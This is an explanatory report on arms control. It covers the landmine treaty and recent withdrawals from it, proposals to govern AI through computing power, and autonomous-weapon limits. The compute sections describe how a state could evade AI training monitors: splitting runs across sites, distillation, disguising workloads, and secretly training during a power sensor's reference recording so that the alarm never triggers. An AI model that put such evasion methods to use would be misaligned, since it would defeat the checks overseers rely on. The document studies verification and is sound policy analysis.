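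Finally, the campaign reversed the burden of proof. Before it, critics had to show why an army should do without mines. Now defence ministries had to explain in public why they needed them, and many struggled to do so. An ICRC study of 26 wars, published in 1996 and endorsed by dozens of serving and retired officers, found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had ever decided a war's outcome. After enough governments had changed sides, others followed because they did not want to be seen with the holdouts. Price calls this emulation, which does not require a government to be persuaded.

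In many cases, moral pressure led armies to reconsider whether they needed anti-personnel mines. The mine itself hardly changed between 1990 and 1997, and armies that had stocked it by the million reassessed its value only after campaigners made them defend it. Its limited usefulness, which a sceptic could infer from the ICRC study, therefore does not by itself explain why states gave it up. Price wrote within a year of the signing, too early to know whether the states that accepted the ban would keep to it when they felt threatened. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later borrowed much of the landmine campaign's strategy, although the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubt that it suits those weapons.

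### What members give up

Members of the treaty promise never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They may keep only as many mines as they need to train people to detect and clear them. They may not attach reservations to the treaty.

The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off, as a mine designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is therefore legal if a soldier fires it by remote control but not if it is rigged to a tripwire. Mines designed to be set off by vehicles are also legal, even though they kill civilians in buses and on tractors. Many armies considered them indispensable against tanks, and a treaty that covered them would have had far fewer members.

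Many anti-vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, which explodes if someone tries to move the mine. The treaty expressly allows these devices. Campaigners argue that a mine so sensitive that a passer-by can set it off by accident is still an anti-personnel mine, but some governments disagree. American negotiators thought the exemption unfair, because European armies protected their anti-tank mines with built-in anti-handling devices, while the United States used separate small mines, which the treaty banned.

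Members accept no routine inspections. Checking stocks would have meant opening ammunition depots across each country, and a mine is small enough to hide almost anywhere. Each member instead has a series of deadlines:

- **Within 180 days of joining,** it reports the types and numbers of mines it holds, the areas it knows or suspects to be mined, and its plans for closing or converting factories. It updates the report every year.
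- **Within four years,** it destroys its stockpile.
- **Within ten years,** it clears the minefields under its control, though other members may grant extensions.

If one member suspects another of a violation, it can ask for an explanation. A majority of members can also send a fact-finding mission, though they sent none in the treaty's first 25 years. The campaign's researchers do much of the checking and publish *Landmine Monitor* every year. Laid mines are easier to find than hidden germs or uranium, because they eventually injure somebody or turn up in a clearance team's search.

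This method is better at finding mines than at proving who laid them. Thailand and Cambodia, both members, have disputed since 2025 whether mines that wounded Thai soldiers on their border were newly laid. The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor* found evidence of mine use in the area but could not confirm who was responsible.

### The record in numbers

Earlier editions of *Landmine Monitor* reported that members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. They also counted about a dozen countries as producers in the early 2020s, down from more than 50. Some members missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiles. Belarus finished nine years late, and Greece and Ukraine still had stockpiled mines more than a decade after their deadlines. Clearing mined land is slower still. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams around the world destroyed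 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025 and cleared 163 square kilometres, an area smaller than many cities.

Recorded casualties from mines and other unexploded munitions fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. They then rose above 8,500 in 2016 as wars spread in the Middle East, and have fluctuated since. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that this was 10 percent more than in 2024.

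The casualty figures are a poor measure of whether members obey the treaty. They include victims of unexploded shells, of mines that armies laid decades ago, and of improvised mines made by armed groups. Better record-keeping can also raise the figures. Myanmar (1,891 casualties) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half the world's total in 2025. Syria's number rose by more than 50 percent, mainly because people were returning to their homes after the war.

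New use by governments is a more direct test. In 2019, *Landmine Monitor* could confirm it by only one government, Myanmar's. The 2026 edition lists five: Myanmar, Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran. It also found new use by armed groups in 12 countries, including Colombia and Togo. Of the five governments, only Ukraine's belongs to the treaty. Earlier violations by member governments were rare, though Yemen admitted in 2013 that some of its troops had laid mines in 2011.

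### Restraint outside the treaty

The stigma also influenced some states that never joined the treaty. Israel, Singapore and South Korea suspended exports, and open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and has produced none since 1997. Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path* quotes an official disclosure that the only American use between 1991 and 2014 was "a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002".

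It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the stigma. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines of all kinds in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002 Congress's auditors reported that the Pentagon could not show that these mines had caused any enemy casualties. They also reported that some commanders had worried about their own troops running into the mines. An army that expects to advance quickly also has little use for minefields. But the United States did make an effort to avoid looking like an outlier. It sought substitutes and was the largest funder of mine clearance abroad.

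American policy has changed with almost every president. In 2014 President Obama confined the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. The first Trump administration lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden made an exception to his own policy and agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which had promised not to acquire any when it joined the treaty.

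Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a memo on 2 December 2025. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, the memo removed the geographic limits, let regional commanders decide when to use mines, and ended the destruction of mines that still worked. Hegseth also asked for a new policy within 90 days. The memo keeps an older commitment to use and produce only mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. That roughly matches the 1996 rules, so the United States has gone back to regulating the weapon's use. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, responded that the country faces no military threat for which mines are on balance useful.

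The United States may have used mines again the following spring. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images of BLU-91/B mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. These are anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but they come from the Gator, an air-dropped system that can scatter anti-personnel mines in the same load. CBS News could not verify the images, and the American command for the region declined to comment. Human Rights Watch also asked what the government's current landmine policy was.

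### Five withdrawals and a suspension

In March 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced that they intended to leave the treaty, and Finland followed in April. To withdraw, a member must give six months' notice and explain its reasons.

| | Notice | Exit took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estonia** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No plan to stock or use them when it announced its exit |
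| **Latvia** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | A factory for anti-tank mines, to open in 2028 |
| **Lithuania** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Domestic production |
| **Finland** | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Domestic production |
| **Poland** | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Domestic production, for minefields on its eastern border |

All five withdrawing states cited the threat from Russia. In its notice, reprinted in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland called the treaty "a vital instrument of disarmament diplomacy" but argued that staying in it would put the country at "a grave disadvantage". It said an enemy might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This is an argument from reciprocity, since Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. Poland also blamed Belarus, although Belarus is a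 member of the treaty.

Lithuania had already left another humanitarian treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which was modelled on the landmine ban and prohibits weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Its withdrawal, the first by any country from that convention, took effect in March 2025. The government again cited Russia.

A country can leave the landmine treaty on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine was at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Its best legal argument is that general treaty law permits suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Opponents reply that the parties to a weapons treaty obviously foresaw war, and that the limit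 on wartime withdrawal would be pointless if a country under attack could suspend its obligations instead.

At their meeting in December 2025, the other members sided with the opponents, declared that the treaty does not allow suspension, and asked Ukraine to keep working with them (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). They imposed no penalty, and Ukraine has continued to use mines. They expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals, which were legal. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

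The wartime clause may even have hastened the exits. It stops a member from leaving the ban in the middle of a war, when the temptation is greatest. A government that expects an invasion must therefore leave while it is still at peace, as Poland and its neighbours did, or risk being unable to leave.

### Whether the ban held only in safety

The withdrawals support the view that states gave up mines when they seemed unnecessary and left the ban when mines seemed necessary again. After the Cold War, most European governments did not expect an invasion. Finland and Poland were among the last European Union members to join the ban, both in 2012, and Finland had hesitated largely because of its long border with Russia. The war in Ukraine then changed the military assessment. Defence planners in the region noticed that Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. The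 states that never joined fit the pattern too, since many face a hostile neighbour across a land border.

Defenders of the treaty reply that nearly everyone else has stayed. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently. The president of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention has described the five exits as counterbalanced. But three small countries do not offset the loss of five members that include some of Europe's most heavily armed. Most of the remaining members also face no threat of invasion, so they give up little by staying, and their membership is weak evidence of the norm's strength.

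Norway and Colombia are more telling cases. According to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026), Norway is the only one of Russia's European neighbours in NATO that has not moved towards leaving the treaty. Its government argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines. However, Norway's border with Russia is short, and the country had helped create the treaty. Colombia destroyed its stockpile in 2004 while fighting guerrillas who constantly laid mines, and its army did not resume using them. This was real restraint, although mines suited the guerrillas better than an army that had to patrol the same countryside.

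Governments have therefore weighed the stigma against their security. It was strong enough to make most states give up a useful weapon and to make the United States reluctant to use landmines even though it was free to, but five democracies that feared invasion still left the treaty. They felt the stigma too, since Poland announced its exit "with deep regret" and promised to protect civilians and keep supporting mine clearance elsewhere.

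A state that changes its mind can rearm quickly, because the treaty controls none of the materials or machines needed to make mines. Poland told the United Nations in 1995 that it had stopped making anti-personnel mines in the mid-1980s, according to ThePrint, and it destroyed the last of its stock in 2016, according to the Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border*. But its state-owned company Belma kept making other kinds of mine, as the treaty allowed. The Geopost's *Poland to start producing anti-personnel mines to lay along eastern border* reports that Belma was making about 100,000 mines a year in late 2025 and thought it could make up to 1.2 million in 2026, including anti-personnel mines. Belma expected Poland to want five or six million mines of all types.

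A newspaper estimate shows where numbers of that size come from. Russia used about 1,500 mines per square kilometre of its defensive line in southern Ukraine in 2023, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to resume anti-personnel mine production* (2026). At that density, a belt one kilometre deep along Poland's 800 km eastern border would need 1.2 million mines. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in February that Poland could mine the border within 48 hours if a threat emerged.

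Production has been slower to start than these statements implied. Belma had no order from the defence ministry when it gave its figures. On 25 November 2026, nine months after Poland's exit, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) still described the manufacture of millions of mines in Poland and Finland as a plan. The remaining obstacles are mostly contractual and financial. Latvia's anti-tank mine factory, announced in February in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding signed for the establishment of an anti-tank mine production* (2026), would have been legal even if Latvia had stayed in the treaty.

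## Controls on AI chips and computing power

The landmine treaty did not control factories, so Poland could plan new mines as soon as it decided to leave. Proposals to limit AI through computing power start with the factories that make the chips. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. In training, thousands of these chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

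Some governments have already based rules on training compute. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both rules relied on developers' own figures. Rival states would want better evidence than self-reporting.

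### Four properties

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues, for four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips working together. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the American government learned when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Finally, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.

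The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three. In 2024 NVIDIA had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre processors of this kind. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three companies make the fast memory that the chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

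Only very large clusters are easy to detect. A few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building, and even a large data centre could be hidden underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also does not reveal what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues accept these limits and recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, which works only as long as small-scale computing is not dangerous.

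### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Mines produce ore, mills concentrate it, and enrichment plants turn the concentrate into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories produce chips, and data centres use them to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring at several stages.

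The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because a chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium that goes through it, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The difference matters greatly for inspection because nuclear safeguards depend on measuring material, and enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. A chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as before, so an inspector who arrives late has to rely on logs or recordings.

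The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear dual-use goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on one company. A modern chip factory is also far harder to copy than a basic centrifuge, which most of the countries that Kemp studied managed to build.

Uranium is easier to detect than AI chips because it is radioactive and chips give off no similar signal. Border guards can screen cargo for uranium, and inspectors can identify it by its emissions.

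Uranium also has few uses apart from weapons and power stations, while the same AI chips can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as having "a much more dual-use nature than fissile materials". Chips are also already widespread, whereas the United States had the only large enrichment plants when the consultants of 1946 proposed international ownership of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the facilities it had identified, all of them large, held only 15 percent of the total.

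AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds the objection that even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while slightly better AI usually brings only a slight advantage. Negotiators therefore have no obvious line to settle on, such as "no gas" or "no bomb". They have to choose a numerical limit, and they can always argue for a different one.

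### How many chips a threshold implies

The size of a training run is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) therefore needs about 325 chips, which would have cost roughly $10 million in 2025. A developer willing to wait 180 days would need half as many.

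The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time, because developers find better algorithms and data. If it halves every *d* months, then after *t* months the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/d)

where C₀ is the requirement today. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the requirement has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, so *d* is about 7.6 months. The table applies that trend to a 90-day run.

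| Threshold | Where it appears | H100s needed now | For the same ability after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | Revoked American order | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | EU AI Act | 3,250 | 1,080 | 360 | 120 |
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | Draft superintelligence treaty | 325 | 108 | 36 | 12 |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Only the largest run in the table needs a site that big today, and on this trend it would no longer need one in about 13 months. By contrast, physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. If the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg shrank as fast as the compute requirement, it would fall to about 300 grams in three years.

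The trend is an average and could speed up or slow down. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold on its own. AI systems that do AI research might find such improvements more often.

However, developers have kept increasing the size of their largest training runs, so the newest abilities have tended to appear first in the biggest and most visible data centres. Compute controls are therefore more useful for monitoring the most advanced models than for preventing people from obtaining any particular ability. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the controls may affect when an ability spreads and who gets it, but not whether it spreads.

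Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that would lower it whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less compute. But each cut would bring smaller and more numerous computers under inspection. If the trend continued, the rule would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring these would be possible and think it would be wrong to try.

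### Inference, split training and copied weights

A limit on training compute misses abilities that come from other sources. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra inference without another training run. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it. Through distillation, a developer can also use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the limit.

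Developers can also split a training run among several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest clusters. But a state that wanted to evade a treaty might accept a slower method. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

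Controls on the chips used for training don't stop someone from copying a trained model's weights, a gap with no nuclear equivalent. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who copies weights gets the product of the whole training run and needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

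### What export controls have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are a supplier regime rather than an agreed limit, but they are the best evidence so far of how well governments can keep chips from a determined buyer.

Some chips get past the controls. AI Frontiers' 2025 essay cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China, while Ansari quotes another researcher who judges the diversion to be relatively small. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips.

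Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, meant to close this gap. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely.

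China has been slower to replace American chips with its own. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

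The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed model on the market. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

These lags of only a few months compare released models, and Chinese developers built theirs while they could still rent Nvidia chips. The lags therefore reflect a leaky control and are weak evidence of how much a tight one would delay China. Moonshot's reported fears suggest that a tighter control would delay the company more. As with missiles, a tighter control would also give China more reason to build its own industry.

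### Ways to check

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure declared chips are used only for permitted work. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to fail as thresholds drop, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. Most of the eight proposals they reviewed focus on chips inspectors already know about.

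The table summarises the main methods, mostly using Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Records each chip from factory to data centre | Near-term | Misses chips sold before it began |
| **Location check** | Times a chip's reply to servers at known places | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research | A thief who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
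| **On-chip meter or licence** | Counts operations, or shuts the chip down when a licence expires | Needs research | Owners can tamper with chips, and governments may refuse a foreign off-switch |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Inspectors count chips and examine the site | Available now | Labour-intensive and intrusive |
| **Workload check** | Identifies training from power use or data traffic | Available where operators cooperate | Operators may disguise the work |
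| **Re-running declared work** | Repeats part of a declared run to confirm the records | Needs research | Needs computers that both sides trust |

The location check works because no signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a simpler check, which is to ask buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had passed those chips on to a smuggler could not comply.

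On-chip meters would give more detailed evidence but may arrive late. Ansari quotes an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If the compute needed for any of today's AI abilities falls threefold each year, it would have fallen at least 400-fold by then.

Workload checks are further along, though only in small tests. Earlier studies used power or activity patterns to distinguish training from other work with 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but in one of them detection dropped to 43 percent for a particular disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9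 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The method's weak point is its reference recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm at a level that 5 percent of this recording would exceed. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the alarm level rises and hidden training can go undetected. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of recording made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and nothing alerted the inspector. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, so it does not show that the method would work on a cluster of thousands of chips.

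*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining verification methods so that a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. The six layers are security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work if the workforce were loyal. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

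Inspectors might not need to wait for that research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to staff, data centres, code and internal messages. Scher and Thiergart likewise think physical access can often make up for missing technology. But each country would see almost everything the other's AI companies do, and finding hidden projects would still require tracing chips.

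### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most complete example of a compute treaty. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do so safely. They fear superintelligence could otherwise cause human extinction.

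Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using existing models. The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025 took about four times as much compute.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A facility outside the system would itself be a violation, as in the 1946 plan for atomic energy. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to declared ones.

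Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit makes a banned run impractically slow for now. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so a small unmonitored cluster could carry out runs that are supposed to need approval. And if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, after about 18 months those 16 chips could train in a year a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

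For this reason the draft also restricts research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors also review training data for forbidden improvements, but acknowledges that these might be hard to define in a treaty. The consultants of 1946 rejected an inspection system that would have had to keep track of scientists, but Scher and colleagues propose something similar because controlling the chips is not enough.

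An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Its decisions, including whether to approve challenge inspections, would require consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection on its own soil. Each would still have its own intelligence services. Countries outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips. Members could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions or, in the end, by disrupting it.

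The treaty would also leave the chips in place. A country that withdrew could resume training quickly, whereas one that had dismantled its chips and factories might need a decade to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept a shorter warning time in exchange. They also concede that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty at the time of writing.

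### Why better monitoring may narrow agreement

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detection and disclosure suggests that better monitoring technology should help, because a state could prove its compliance while revealing less. Daley argues that with AI the opposite can happen.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size, and inspectors receive records of how many chips each cluster used and when. These records also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's data centres are, and how quickly the country could mobilise them in a crisis. Better analysis makes hidden runs easier to catch, but it also makes such secrets easier to extract from harmless-looking data. The other side can store the records and study them years later with stronger AI. A cautious government will therefore release less, which leaves its rival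 less certain that it is complying.

Politics then raises the standard of proof for verification. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not settle the difference, because it depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley thinks opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every imaginable way to evade it as proof that nobody can verify it. Meeting their demands would require more intrusive monitoring, which would revive the fear of spying.

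Daley's remedy is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors kept. Daley admits it is conjecture that this can work against a hostile government. The factory sensor from the missile talks of the 1980s is some reason for hope, but a sensor can measure a missile's size, whereas forbidden and permitted AI work can run on identical chips.

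The argument also depends on how much a rival already knows. AI Frontiers' 2026 proposal assumes that states can steal most AI companies' secrets anyway, so inspectors would reveal little more. That may be true of commercial laboratories, but it is less plausible for clusters that serve intelligence agencies or the armed forces. A treaty that exempted those clusters would leave an obvious place to hide a forbidden run.

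### What rivals could gain

No inspection system will persuade a state to accept limits it does not want. Daley therefore looks for a smaller bargain than a halt, in which each side only warns the other of large training runs. Two rivals might accept this if both expect to keep developing AI and fear being surprised. A state in the lead would not accept it if it expects a short head start to bring lasting dominance, because it would value keeping its own training runs secret more than being warned of its rival's.

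A halt would require both governments to fear the technology more than they fear each other. Two proposals from July 2026 point in that direction, though neither is a commitment by a government. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade.

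A more ordinary bargain would exchange chip sales for checks on how the chips are used. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States blocks sales to whole countries partly because it cannot check what buyers do with the chips. If China accepted checks, American companies could sell more chips, and China could buy those that Huawei cannot yet make in quantity. This resembles the exchange of nuclear technology for inspections in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bargain's value to China will fall as Huawei's output grows, so the United States has more to offer now than later. The November rule on remote access withholds more compute without offering a way to regain it by accepting checks.

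Other countries would have demands too. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, describe developing countries' demands for shared access to compute and a French commission's complaint that the 2023 American order reinforced American dominance. They also note that the nuclear system took shape slowly, with the IAEA founded eleven years after the first American proposal.

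### Distinguishability and integration

On Vaynman and Volpe's two scales, AI chips fall in the dead zone, where inspection is necessary but states won't tolerate it. A chip training a weapons system looks the same as one training a shopping assistant. Chips are also used throughout the economy and increasingly in the armed forces, so inspectors who checked them everywhere would learn a great deal about both.

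The largest training clusters are better candidates for control. They are few, physically distinctive and dependent on a handful of suppliers, so they are closer to nuclear plants. A treaty could also distinguish large training runs from all other work, instead of military from civilian uses, and workload checks might one day detect that difference. Integration would still be a problem because one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies. Daley therefore places frontier compute "uneasily" between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is not. Governments could make frontier compute easier to control by moving the most powerful chips into separate, monitored sites, but this would gradually become less effective as compute requirements fall.

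No past arms control treaty has limited a component as widely used as the AI chip. Fissile material has few civilian uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules leave out chlorine because too many ordinary businesses need it. To limit a common component, states would have to open much of their economies to inspection and give up civilian benefits they may value more than the restraint. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group cover electronics and machine tools, but they restrict only exports, so members can use as many as they like themselves.

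## Limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, much longer than they have discussed limits on AI chips. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The talks have dealt with how armies may design and use these weapons, and hardly at all with the chips, motors and batteries in them.

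Some autonomous weapons are old. The ICRC regards a landmine as a rudimentary one, since whoever steps on it sets it off. Warships have carried the American Phalanx gun since 1980. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile and fires before a sailor could react. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it picks up a radar signal and then dives into the transmitter. Newer drones carry a camera and a small computer that can recognise a tank or a person.

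A ban on every weapon that fits the definition would outlaw Phalanx, which navies rely on and few people object to. Regulating only how weapons are used would permit every system, subject to conditions, including the systems that campaigners find most repugnant. Most governments that want new law have therefore settled on a mixture of bans and use regulations.

### The two-tier proposal

The ICRC set out the best-known version in 2021. Its first tier consists of two prohibitions. One covers autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The other covers autonomous weapons that are "designed or used to apply force against persons". The second tier would regulate everything else by limiting:

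- the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
- how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- the situations in which an army uses it, for example only where no civilians are present
- how people supervise it, so that they can step in and switch it off

Suppose an army sends a drone to spend twenty minutes searching a few square kilometres of empty steppe for one model of air-defence vehicle. The second tier could allow this. Sending the same drone to search a town all day for anything military would probably break several of the limits, and using it to hunt soldiers on foot would fall under the ban.

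The case for the first prohibition is mainly legal. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and nobody can judge this for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. The case for the second is partly practical and partly moral. Software may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and many people think a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it never makes a mistake.

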